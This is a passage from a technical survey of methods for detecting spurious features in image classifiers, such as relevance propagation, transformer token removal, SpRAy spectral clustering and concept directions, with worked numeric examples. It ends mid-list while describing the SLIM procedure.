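$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} (w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)} \, R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of the lower unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ is its weight into the upper unit $k$, and $w_{jk}^+$ is that weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. $R_k$ is the relevance that unit $k$ has received. A lower unit usually feeds several upper units, so its total relevance is the sum of the shares they pass down. With $\gamma = 0$, the rule distributes relevance in proportion to each lower unit's contribution, $a_j w_{jk}$, and a larger $\gamma$ favours positive contributions.

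In the network that relies on water, the class score for the image with the bird in the corner is 0.2 × 1 + 1 × 1.5 = 1.7. With $\gamma = 0$, the bird channel receives 0.2 of this score and the water channel receives 1.5. Propagating these values back through the averaging step assigns all of the bird's 0.2 to its one position and splits the water's 1.5 into 0.5 for each of its three positions.

One layer further down, suppose a water unit has relevance 0.5 and activation 2, to which a ripple detector contributed 3 and a leaf detector −1. The ripple detector then receives relevance 3/2 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the leaf detector −1/2 × 0.5 = −0.25. With $\gamma = 1$, the ripple contribution doubles to 6 while the leaf contribution stays at −1, so they receive 6/5 × 0.5 = 0.6 and −1/5 × 0.5 = −0.1. The total is 0.5 in both cases.

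This property is called conservation. As *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of such methods, shows, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer if the network has no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input):

$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k$$

Conservation makes the scores easy to interpret as parts of a prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that each input gets the right share. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical comparison of explanation methods, notes that under some rules, an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. The basic rule also becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because its denominator approaches zero. The usual remedy, the epsilon rule, adds a small constant to the denominator.

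Different layers need different rules, and the advice on which rule to use where is inconsistent. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* uses the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle and a special rule for pixels at the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* assigns the gamma rule to the upper layers instead. Groups formed from relevance scores may depend on this choice, so it's worth repeating the grouping with a second set of rules.

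### Pixel maps and hidden-layer scores

Running the propagation down to the input gives a relevance map with one number per pixel. Stopping at a hidden layer gives one number for each channel at each position. Summing these over channels shows where the relevant evidence was, and summing over positions shows which patterns it came from.

In the example above, summing over channels gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is the Grad-CAM map up to scale. Summing over positions gives channel scores of 0.2 for the bird and 1.5 for the water. Moving the bird into the water changes the map to (0, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5) but leaves the channel scores the same, whereas the bird's attention-weighted feature increases.

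At this last layer, the channel scores are the average activations multiplied by the class weights. Like $F_A$, they add only information about how the classifier uses the features. Relevance scores at lower layers add more, because they depend on everything the network computes between that layer and its output.

Pixel maps are also a problem for grouping, because clustering them compares images position by position. Suppose a network's predictions for two photographs both depend on a ruler, which lies along the left edge of one and the top edge of the other. The two pixel maps barely overlap, so a clustering algorithm treats the images as unrelated. A channel that responds to rulers would have high relevance for both images.

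Pahde and colleagues observed this in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma in ISIC photographs. Clustering the pixel maps found images with a black circle around the lesion, a mark left by the microscope in the same place each time. It did not find the images with rulers, which were scattered all over the pixel-based plot. Clustering relevance scores from a hidden layer, after the third of the network's four main blocks, found both kinds of image.

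Hidden layers also help when features overlap in the image. A pixel map may highlight a lesion whether the network used its irregular outline, its colour or a tint that the camera added. This is because, as *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) explains, each pixel's relevance is a weighted sum of what it received through all the units above it, and the total doesn't show the role of each unit. In the melanoma network, Pahde and colleagues clustered the channels by their relevance across images and found a group related to a bluish tint, the kind of cue that SLIM's maps miss.

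Concept relevance propagation shows what a channel responds to by running the backward pass through that channel alone and blocking the others in its layer. This produces a separate pixel map for each channel. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies the method to a network for genomic sequences, which suggests that it isn't limited to photographs. The paper treats each convolutional filter as one concept and sums its relevance over positions.

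Pahde and colleagues take the maximum over positions instead of the sum. In the example, the sums are 1.5 for the water and 0.2 for the bird, a ratio of 7.5, while the maxima are 0.5 and 0.2, a ratio of 2.5. Taking the maximum therefore gives less weight to features that cover much of the image and relatively more to small, intense ones such as a watermark.

Which features can be detected also depends on the layer. Pahde and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to activations from different layers, and the classifiers could identify chest X-rays with a pacemaker in layers close to the output but not in earlier ones. Several channels may also respond to the same thing, or one channel may respond to several unrelated things. Similar relevance scores are therefore a reason to look at a set of images together, but they don't identify the feature by themselves.

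### Attention weights in transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a token, a list of numbers. A common version, ViT-B/16, turns a 224×224-pixel image into 196 patch tokens. In each layer, several attention heads update the tokens by mixing information between them. The attention weights measure how much each token takes from every other, but reading them as an attention map can be misleading.

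They give only half of the calculation. As Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, write it, token $i$ contributes the following through one head:

$$\tilde{z}_i = a_i \, W_{VO} \, z_i$$

The weight $a_i$ is the attention, $z_i$ is the token, and the matrix $W_{VO}$ determines what the head passes on from it. The token's contribution to a class is how far $\tilde{z}_i$ points in the direction of that class. Suppose a head gives a water patch an attention weight of 0.7, and the patch would add 0.1 to the waterbird score at a weight of 1. The patch then contributes 0.07. A patch showing the bill has an attention weight of only 0.1 but would add 2 at a weight of 1, so it contributes 0.2. The water patch ranks first by raw attention, although the bill patch contributes nearly three times as much to the score.

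Tokens also exchange information in every layer, so by the later layers the token for a patch of water may hold information about the bird next to it. Attribution methods such as relevance propagation account for this exchange, but they need a rule for every kind of operation in the network. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which propagates relevance through the graph of operations that deep learning software already records for computing gradients. It can therefore handle different architectures without a separate implementation for each.

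### Removing tokens one at a time

A more direct approach is to remove part of the image and measure how the prediction changes. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) chose this approach in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* because some attribution methods produce convincing maps even for networks with random weights. They delete one token, run the transformer on the remaining 195, and record the drop in the probability of the correct class. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.84, the token has an influence of 0.06.

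A transformer accepts inputs of varying length, so the method can leave the token out. This largely avoids the problem with blanked-out backgrounds, where a network may respond to the blank area itself. The method requires 197 passes per image, or about 945,000 for the Waterbirds training set, compared with 4,795 for saving the activations.

The token map, with 196 influence scores per image, can replace the Grad-CAM map. When the object's location is known, the token map can also yield a single score. Kang and colleagues divide the largest or average influence of tokens outside the object's bounding box by the same measure for tokens inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the tokens outside the box had more influence.

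*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* applied this to about 39,000 ImageNet validation images and three transformers with the same architecture. One learned from labels, and the other two, DINO and MAE, learned mainly from unlabelled images. The table gives the paper's mean ratios. An image is "correct" if all three models classified it correctly and "misclassified" if at least one did not.

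| Model | Ratio of largest influences, correct | Ratio of largest influences, misclassified | Ratio of averages, correct | Ratio of averages, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

DINO relied least on the surroundings, so reliance depends on the training method as well as on the data and architecture. Kang and colleagues also conclude that correctly classified images involve less spurious evidence. The largest influences support this conclusion for all three models, but the averages support it only for DINO.

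Images with high ratios included some with watermarks and some labelled as sports equipment that also showed people. The high ratios also exposed problems with the score. Among correctly classified images, the classes with the highest ratios included ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars, whose boxes may cover a single token. Images of space bars look almost the same as images of typewriter keyboards, but the box is far smaller, so ordinary keyboard features count as evidence from outside the box.

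Box size also affects the two ratios differently. For the supervised model on correct images, the ratio of largest influences fell from 0.88 for the smallest boxes to 0.51 for the largest, while the ratio of averages rose from 0.37 to 0.64. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the largest influence detects spurious features better when objects are small. Part of the difference may come from the number of scores being compared, since the highest of 170 outside scores will tend to exceed the highest of 26 inside scores even if location has no effect.

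The method's main weakness for backgrounds is redundancy. If a hundred tokens show water, removing any one of them may hardly change the prediction, so each has little influence even though the water as a whole decides the outcome. Kang and colleagues note that their scores leave out such interactions between tokens. The method suits small cues such as watermarks, but for backgrounds it would be better to remove whole regions at once.

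### Attention heads that carry the spurious feature

Yeo and colleagues looked for spurious features in a transformer's attention heads instead of in regions of the image. They studied CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of short texts such as "a photo of a waterbird". The image embedding is a sum of contributions from the heads and other layers, so the class score is also a sum that includes a separate term for each head.

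Their procedure compares minority examples that CLIP gets wrong with minority examples that it gets right:

1. For each image and head, compute the contribution to one class minus the contribution to the other.
2. Record which head contributes most for that image.
3. Work out how often each head comes first among the misclassified minority examples and among the correctly classified ones.
4. Mark heads that are clearly more prominent in the misclassified images as spurious, and heads more prominent in the correct ones as carriers of the class.

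An image of a waterbird on land gives CLIP conflicting evidence. If CLIP classifies the image as a landbird, the heads that respond to the background have probably outweighed the heads that respond to the bird.

To test the result, Yeo and colleagues replaced the output of the spurious heads with its average over the dataset and strengthened the class heads using text descriptions of the birds. Without retraining, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 49.7% to 73.3% in the smallest of three CLIP models and from 44.5% to 74.6% in the middle one. Doing the same to random heads worked poorly, so the choice of heads matters. However, strengthening the class heads helped much more than neutralising the spurious ones, so the overall gain is weak evidence that the spurious heads were correctly identified.

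In a follow-up experiment, Yeo and colleagues changed the task to naming the background and searched again, and a different head ranked highest. Disabling the newly found heads hurt CLIP's ability to name the background far more than disabling the original ones. Disabling the original heads also did little harm when CLIP had to name the bird and the background together. They concluded that the original heads link backgrounds to bird classes, while other heads represent the background itself. For gender and occupation, the same heads represented gender and linked it to occupation.

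Separate parts of one network thus reflect the distinction between containing a feature and relying on it. The outputs of the background heads would suit grouping images by whether water is present, and those of the linking heads would suit grouping them by the model's reliance on it. This use is untested, because Yeo and colleagues used the heads only to correct CLIP. The search for these heads also needs minority examples to start from. Yeo and colleagues took these from a labelled validation set, but the two larger models did slightly better with background labels predicted by CLIP itself than with the true labels.

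### Cues that are absent

Standard attention and relevance maps can only highlight what is in the image, but *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network may also rely on a cue being absent. Suppose a network's landbird score has a weight of −1 on the water channel. In a picture of a landbird in a forest, the water channel is zero, so it contributes nothing and receives no relevance. If water appeared with an average activation of 1.5, the score would drop by 1.5. The score therefore depends on the absence of water, which the map for the forest picture doesn't show.

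Hesse and colleagues first demonstrated this with a tiny network that learned to detect whether an image contains a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to red and blue pixels and a negative one to green pixels. A standard attribution method highlighted the red and blue pixels, which carry no information about the class, and missed the green pixel, which determines the class.

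Networks trained on ImageNet do something similar. For each channel near the output of a ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted in small patches that had activated it least. This lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.03, while random patches lowered it only to 0.16. Many channels responded to one dog breed and were suppressed by features of a similar breed.

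The consequences are clearest in their experiment with skin lesions. They added an artificial coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They trained one network normally. They trained a second with an added penalty for relevance on the patch when predicting "benign", which is a common way to correct a known spurious feature. For a third, the penalty also covered the "malignant" output.

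| Test images | Ordinary training | Penalty on "benign" only | Penalty on both outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 4% | 66% | 74% |
| Malignant, no patch | 99% | 88% | 88% |
| Malignant, with patch | 0% | 17% | 43% |

With the penalty on "benign" only, the patches' share of relevance in benign images fell from 40% to 8%, so the network seemed to have stopped using them. But it still misclassified 83% of malignant lesions with a patch. It had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy, which the maps for "benign" could not show. Penalising both outputs helped, and average accuracy on images without patches reached 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. Hesse and colleagues conclude that this removed the bias, but accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch was only 43%, which suggests that some bias remained.

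This limitation affects grouping. The network may classify one malignant lesion correctly because of its irregular border, and another because there is no patch beside it. In both cases the map can only highlight skin, so the two images may end up close together in an attention space. The same problem arises with landbirds on land if the network partly recognises them by the lack of water.

The remedy is to compute each class's maps on images from other classes as well. On a benign image with a patch, the map for "malignant" has negative values on the patch, showing that the patch suppresses that prediction. Standard Grad-CAM discards negative values, so it has to be modified to keep them. In the skin-lesion experiment, the extra maps roughly doubled the compute needed for training, and the added compute grows with the number of classes. Hesse and colleagues caution that attributions are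 noisy and that a negative value doesn't prove that the model relies on a cue's absence. Adding the suspected cue to images that lack it and measuring how the prediction changes can settle individual cases.

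## Projecting and clustering the representations

Clustering groups the training images by their vectors of activations, attention-weighted features or relevance scores. It needs no labels, so it suits the search for a spurious feature that nobody has identified yet. If a few images with the feature are already known, it is usually easier to find a direction in the vector space that corresponds to the feature and rank the other images along it.

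### Within one class or across classes

In the later layers of a trained classifier, images often differ most by class, so clustering the whole dataset at once may just return the classes. Pahde and colleagues therefore clustered only melanoma images, to find different ways the model reached the same prediction. Clustering across classes is useful when the spurious feature is strong enough to pull images of different classes together, a condition that Le and colleagues' method requires.

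Clustering within each class doesn't link clusters from different classes that share a spurious feature, such as a waterbird cluster and a landbird cluster that both consist of water scenes. Group DRO doesn't need these links because it can treat every cluster as a separate group, but a person trying to name the spurious feature does need them.

### Spectral relevance analysis

The best-known procedure for clustering relevance maps is spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied to one class at a time. It has six steps:

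1. **Maps.** Compute a relevance map for every image in the class and shrink the maps to a common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues summed the relevance within each cell of a 20-by-20 grid, and grids from 5-by-5 to 50-by-50 gave similar results.
2. **Similarity graph.** Treat each map as a node and connect it to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with $k$ close to the natural logarithm of the number of images. The similarity $s_{ij}$ is 1 for connected maps and 0 for the rest. Another option is a graded similarity that falls with distance, such as $\exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ for maps $h_i$ and $h_j$.
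3. **Graph Laplacian.** Add up each map's similarities to get its degree, put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and compute $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ contains the similarities.
4. **Eigenvectors.** Find the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues and write them side by side as columns. Row $i$ is then a short new description of map $i$, called its spectral embedding.
5. **Eigengap.** Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for a large jump. A jump after the third eigenvalue suggests three clusters.
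6. **Clusters.** Run an ordinary algorithm such as k-means on the rows.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used a symmetric version of $L$ that has the same eigenvalues. They don't explain why they preferred this procedure to plain k-means. Delzer and Bender suggest one reason may be that it also finds irregularly shaped clusters. Two maps that are far apart can share a cluster if a chain of similar maps connects them.

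The eigenvalues count clusters because of an identity that von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, proves for the simpler matrix $D - S$. If $f$ assigns a number $f_i$ to each map, then

$$f^\top (D - S) f = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

This is zero only if connected maps always have the same number. In a graph with three unconnected pieces, each piece can have its own number, so there are three independent solutions and the eigenvalue zero occurs three times. The same count holds for $L$. Real clusters are rarely completely unconnected, so in practice the first few eigenvalues are close to zero, followed by a jump to larger values.

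### An example with four maps

Suppose a class has four relevance maps, two that highlight a bird and two that highlight water. The similarity is 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. Each map's degree, the sum of its similarities to the other maps, is then 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1.

The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) always has the eigenvalue 0. The vector (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the pairs, has the eigenvalue 1 − (0.9 − 0.2)/1.1 = 0.364. The vectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), which split a pair, both have the eigenvalue 1 + 0.9/1.1 = 1.818. The largest gap between eigenvalues comes after the second, which indicates two groups. The signs in the second eigenvector show which maps belong together.

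The table shows what happens as the pairs become more alike.

| Similarity across pairs | Eigenvalues | Gap after first | Gap after second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.364, 1.818, 1.818 | 0.364 | 1.455 |
| 0.3 | 0, 0.8, 1.6, 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0, 1.053, 1.474, 1.474 | 1.053 | 0.421 |

At 0.3, the gaps no longer favour two groups over one, although maps within a pair are still three times as similar as maps from different pairs. The second eigenvector would also separate the pairs correctly. The eigengap can therefore miss a grouping that the embedding contains, so it's worth looking at two or three clusters even when the eigenvalues suggest one.

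Von Luxburg likewise finds that the eigengap works well for pronounced clusters and gives ambiguous results for ambiguous data. Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated a demonstration from her tutorial, using points drawn from four normal distributions with means of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The gap after the fourth eigenvalue was clear when the standard deviation was 0.2 or 0.4, but had disappeared at 0.8.

Von Luxburg recommends nearest-neighbour graphs as a first choice, but warns that the results can be quite sensitive to the type of graph and its settings. If $k$, the number of neighbours, is too small, the graph may break into accidental pieces, which the algorithm returns as clusters. If $k$ is too large, small groups can't separate. For the 1,113 waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set, setting $k$ to roughly the logarithm of the number of images gives $k = 7$. A group of seven or fewer images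 then can't form its own piece, because each image connects to at least one outside the group.

### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested SpRAy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. They compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise local image patterns. On horses, the two had similar average precision, 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

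About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, a line of text near the bottom naming the website they came from. The Fisher vector classifier relied on this tag to recognise horses. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it predicted "horse".

SpRAy found four clusters in this classifier's relevance maps for horses. One highlighted horses and riders, another highlighted hurdles and other parts of the riding scene, and two highlighted the tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. The tag probably produced two clusters because resizing the maps put it in different places.

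For the Fisher vector maps, the eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and fourth. For the raw photographs and the neural network's maps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster. The raw photographs are a weak comparison because the tag covers few pixels. The neural network is a better comparison because it was given the same tags, did not rely on them, and produced no tag cluster.

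However, the researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting individual maps. The neural network's aeroplane maps are a fairer test of whether SpRAy can reveal unknown problems, because the researchers had missed the problem there when they inspected all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square inputs, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, this often produced plain blue strips at the top and bottom, and the researchers used SpRAy to find a cluster of images in which the network relied on those strips. Padding with random noise instead lowered the aeroplane score more than any other padding they tried.

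They also used the eigenvalues to decide which classes to inspect first. A small second eigenvalue means that a class nearly splits into two separate clusters. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses ranked first of the 20 classes and boats second. The classifier recognised boats by the water around and below them.

### Ranking a thousand classes

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to compare the eigenvalues by hand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* therefore adds a score for how well the clusters in each class separate. It clusters the spectral embedding in several ways, for example with different numbers of clusters. For each clustering, Fisher discriminant analysis finds the directions in which the clusters are far apart compared with their internal spread. The class score is the average separation across clusterings.

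The laptop class had one of the highest scores because it contained a large cluster of nearly identical pictures. In other high-scoring classes, the researchers found mannequins wearing stoles and a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks. To test the ranking, they inspected the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the highest, the score was a good guide to which classes contained a suspected spurious feature. In the other two sets, it did little better than chance, and some of the lowest-scoring classes had such features too. The score can therefore help in choosing which classes to inspect first, but a low score doesn't rule out a spurious feature.

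A controlled experiment in the same paper shows why. The researchers trained ten networks on handwritten digits, each time colouring 20% of the images of a different digit. They then measured how far accuracy fell when every validation image had that colour. For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, the clusters separated well and accuracy fell below 30%, so SpRAy correctly flagged the colour. For 8, the colour lowered accuracy considerably, but the separation score was close to zero. For 1, the clusters separated well although the colour lowered accuracy comparatively little. SpRAy can therefore miss a feature that the model relies on, or separate images by one that has little effect on its predictions. Delzer and Bender report similar trouble with complex features and severe imbalance.

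The layer also changes which clusters stand out. Separation was greatest in the pixel maps for laptops and in an intermediate layer for swimming trunks. The researchers divided the swimming trunks images into 32 clusters in that layer. The two clusters that contributed most to the score contained good examples of swimming trunks, and only the third, made up of male upper bodies, reflected a spurious feature.

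### K-means, the elbow rule and density

K-means is simpler and can run directly on the original vectors. It looks for cluster centres that minimise the sum of squared distances between each vector and its nearest centre. This favours large, round clusters of similar size, so k-means is poorly suited to finding minority groups.

Suppose the 1,057 waterbirds on water and the 56 on land each form a bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the clouds' centres are 3 apart. Giving each cloud its own cluster reduces the sum of squares by

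$$\frac{1057 \times 56}{1113} \times 3^2 \approx 479$$

Cutting the whole class in half along an unrelated axis reduces the k-means objective by $1113 \times 2/\pi \approx 709$. With two clusters, k-means therefore makes this cut instead of splitting the class by group, even though the groups are well separated.

The usual remedy is to use more clusters, and the elbow rule is a common way to choose how many. It plots the sum of squares against the number of clusters and picks the point where the curve bends, because adding clusters beyond that point brings little improvement. In the example above, with ten dimensions, isolating the waterbirds on land removes only about 4% of the total sum of squares, so there may be no visible bend. For finding minority groups, it's safer to use more clusters than the elbow rule gives and merge those that look alike, though this leaves more clusters to inspect.

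Density-based methods such as DBSCAN don't need the number of clusters in advance. DBSCAN counts the neighbours of each point within a fixed radius, links points in crowded regions into clusters, and labels isolated points as noise. It can find a small, tight cluster, such as images with the same watermark, that k-means would absorb into a larger one.

DBSCAN's weakness is that it uses a single radius for all clusters. Von Luxburg describes the same problem in graphs that connect all points within a fixed distance, where a radius that tightly connects a dense cluster may barely connect a sparse one. Waterbirds on land may well be sparse, because there are few of them and their backgrounds vary. DBSCAN could then label many of them as noise, so the unassigned images need inspecting as well.

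*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* runs k-means or DBSCAN on the spectral embedding. This avoids some of these problems because the embedding already places points that are connected in the similarity graph close together, but the clustering can't recover a group that was not separated in the graph.

### What two-dimensional maps distort

UMAP and t-SNE turn long vectors into points on a plane. For each image, t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that other images are its neighbours, then arranges the points so that distances on the plane give similar probabilities. UMAP builds a weighted graph of nearest neighbours, then pulls connected points together and pushes others apart. Both are useful for looking at data, but neither assigns images to clusters.

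Some distortion is unavoidable when representations are projected onto a plane. Four groups can all be equally far apart in three or more dimensions, but not in two. The closest arrangement is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides, so two pairs of groups look less related than the others even though all the pairs were equally far apart before projection.

These methods also add distortions. Because t-SNE adjusts its distance scale around each point, a tight cluster and a loose one can end up about the same size. The gaps between clusters mean little in either method. Both can also break a continuous range, such as birds ranging from near to far, into separate clumps. A different random start or neighbourhood size may change the layout.

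Clustering on the plane carries these distortions into the groups, because k-means relies on distances between clusters and DBSCAN relies on densities, and the plane distorts both. Clustering should therefore take place in the original space or in a spectral embedding with enough dimensions, and the plane should only display the result. Even then, a plot whose colours match its clumps only weakly confirms the clusters if both come from the same spectral embedding, as they do in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*.

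SLIM copies people's judgements between neighbouring images in a two-dimensional UMAP space, so it depends on local neighbourhoods. This is safer than relying on the distances between clusters, because UMAP is designed mainly to preserve local neighbourhoods. A simple check is to count how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours on the plane are also close in the original space. Labels shouldn't be copied from images whose neighbours change from one run to the next.

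### Concept directions

When someone has found a few images with a suspected feature, such as rulers beside skin lesions, clustering is no longer necessary. They can collect some images with rulers and some without, run both sets through the reference model, and find a direction in activation space that leads from one set to the other. This is a concept direction $h$, which the literature calls a concept activation vector. The score of any other image is the dot product of the direction and the image's activations:

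$$s(x) = h^\top a(x)$$

Sorting the images by this score puts likely ruler images at the top, and a threshold divides them into two groups. There are two main ways to find $h$. The traditional one is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets and use its weights. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose using the covariance between the activations and the labels instead. If $t_i$ is 1 for images with the feature and 0 for the others, this gives

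$$h = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(t_i - \bar{t})}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}$$

which is simply the average activation with the feature minus the average without it.

The two directions can differ a lot. Suppose a ruler adds 1 to the first of two neurons, and brightness adds 0 or 2 to both. A classifier can detect rulers perfectly by subtracting the second neuron from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). The average activations are (2, 1) with a ruler and (1, 1) without, so the covariance method gives (1, 0).

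| Image | Activations | Score with classifier direction | Score with covariance direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler, dim | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Ruler, bright | (3, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| No ruler, dim | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| No ruler, bright | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 |

The covariance direction correctly describes what a ruler does to the activations. The classifier direction also includes a drop in the second neuron, which rulers don't cause. This difference affects the usual test of whether a model relies on rulers, which multiplies the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations by the concept direction. If the score depends only on the second neuron, rulers have no effect on it. The test correctly gives 0 with the covariance direction, but it gives −1 with the classifier direction, as if rulers lowered the score.

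But the classifier direction is better for sorting images. It perfectly separates images with a ruler from those without one, while the covariance direction ranks a bright image without a ruler above a dim one with a ruler.

*Navigating Neural Space* found the same trade-off in trained networks. The researchers added timestamps to skin-lesion photographs, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. They knew the true direction because they could compare each image with and without the feature. On all three datasets and in every convolutional layer of a VGG16 network, the covariance direction was closer to the true one, while the classifier direction separated the images better. Classifier directions also depended on activation scaling and regularisation strength, and with few examples they could change with the random seed.

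In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues used classifier directions to search for images with rulers, pacemakers and other features. These directions generally ranked the images better than the best single neuron. Some of the highest-scoring images without a ruler or pacemaker label turned out to contain one. The scores can therefore reveal missing labels, and correcting those labels makes it possible to fit a better direction.

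Delzer and Bender advise fitting the direction within one class, because the spurious feature and the class are correlated in the training data. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of images with water show a waterbird, compared with 1.6% of images with land. If the bird and the background each add their own shift to the activations, subtracting the average activations for land images from those for water images gives the full background shift plus 84% of the shift between landbirds and waterbirds. The "water" direction would then largely be a waterbird direction too. Using waterbirds alone roughly cancels the bird's contribution, but it leaves only 56 land images to average, so the direction will be noisier.

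Pahde and colleagues suggest replacing the activations with relevance scores so that the score tracks the model's reliance on the feature instead of the feature's presence. The score then depends on the class being predicted, so it can distinguish a feature that is spurious for one class from the same feature used legitimately for another.

### Class-wise principal components

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, look for useful directions without labelled examples. Their method applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to each class separately. They first multiply each penultimate-layer activation by its weight for class $k$:

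$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ contains the activations, $w_k$ contains the class weights, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The entries of $\psi_k(x)$ add up to the class score, apart from a constant. The principal components $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ of these vectors over the training images of the class then divide the score into parts. Component $l$ contributes

$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi_k(x) - \bar{\psi}_k,\; v_l \big\rangle$$

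where $\bar{\psi}_k$ is the class average. The second factor measures how far an image lies from the average along the component. The first measures how much such a deviation changes the class score. With two features, for example, the components might be (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), whose entries sum to 1.4 and 0.2. An image that deviates by 2 along each gets 2.8 from the first and only 0.4 from the second. Ordinary principal components would treat the two deviations as equal, but $\alpha$ shows that one matters seven times as much to the prediction.

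Neuhaus and colleagues applied this to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because such networks give clearer visualisations. For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variance and, for each component, adjusted a plain grey image to increase $\alpha_l$. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network assigned to the class most confidently. A person compared each generated image with the five training images that had the highest $\alpha_l$, which took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person checked the results, 322 components in 233 classes counted as spurious.

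One spurious feature was the bird feeder in the hummingbird class. About 15% of the training images showed a feeder, and another component captured a further 15% that showed part of one. Sorting the class by $\alpha_l$ puts such images first, although Neuhaus and colleagues note that labelling them all this way would still take a lot of manual work.

The component with the most variance may not be the spurious one. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* tested a detector that scores images by how far their activations deviate along the first principal component of their class. When the researchers added a small grey patch to 25% of the aeroplane photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, the detector ranked the patched images barely better than chance. A patched aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane to the network, so the patch accounts for little of the variation within the class. The detector worked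 perfectly when the researchers instead patched images of other classes and relabelled them as aeroplanes.

Rare features are even harder to find this way. If a feature appears in a share $p$ of a class and shifts the activations by a distance $d$, it adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance along that direction. A feature in 15% of images adds $0.128d^2$, while one in 1% adds $0.0099d^2$, about a thirteenth as much, and may fall outside the 128 components examined. Pahde and colleagues also caution that the method isn't guaranteed to produce a component for any particular spurious feature, since it finds statistical patterns regardless of what they depict.

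## Deciding which groups reflect a spurious feature

The images in a cluster are alike, but the feature they share may not be spurious. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the feature defines the class, and an experiment is needed to test whether the model relies on it.

A website's source tag is clearly irrelevant to whether an image shows a horse, but spurious features are harder to identify in medical images. Pahde and colleagues note that a dermatologist's skin markings have medical meaning even though they have no causal effect on the outcome. They also warn that an unusual cluster may reflect a clinically valid pattern that the model rarely uses. For example, one of GEORGE's clusters contains lesions that had needed a biopsy, which is a medical difference rather than an artefact.

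Spurious features do not always produce small, isolated clusters. Pahde and colleagues added static noise to half of the heart recordings with one diagnosis. The altered recordings formed a coherent group, but it lay among the typical recordings, so someone inspecting only the outliers would have missed it.

### Judging the model's attention

SLIM reduces the judgement to a simple question about a small number of images. Xuan and colleagues proceed as follows:

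1. Divide the attention space, where neighbouring images have similar content and attention maps, into $n$ clusters with k-means.
2. Pick the image nearest the centre of each cluster.
3. Show a person this image next to a copy with the attention map laid over it. The person chooses between two descriptions of the highlighted region, one of which is "some part of" the predicted object. The answer is an attention-correctness label.
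4. Spread the $n$ answers to all the other images.

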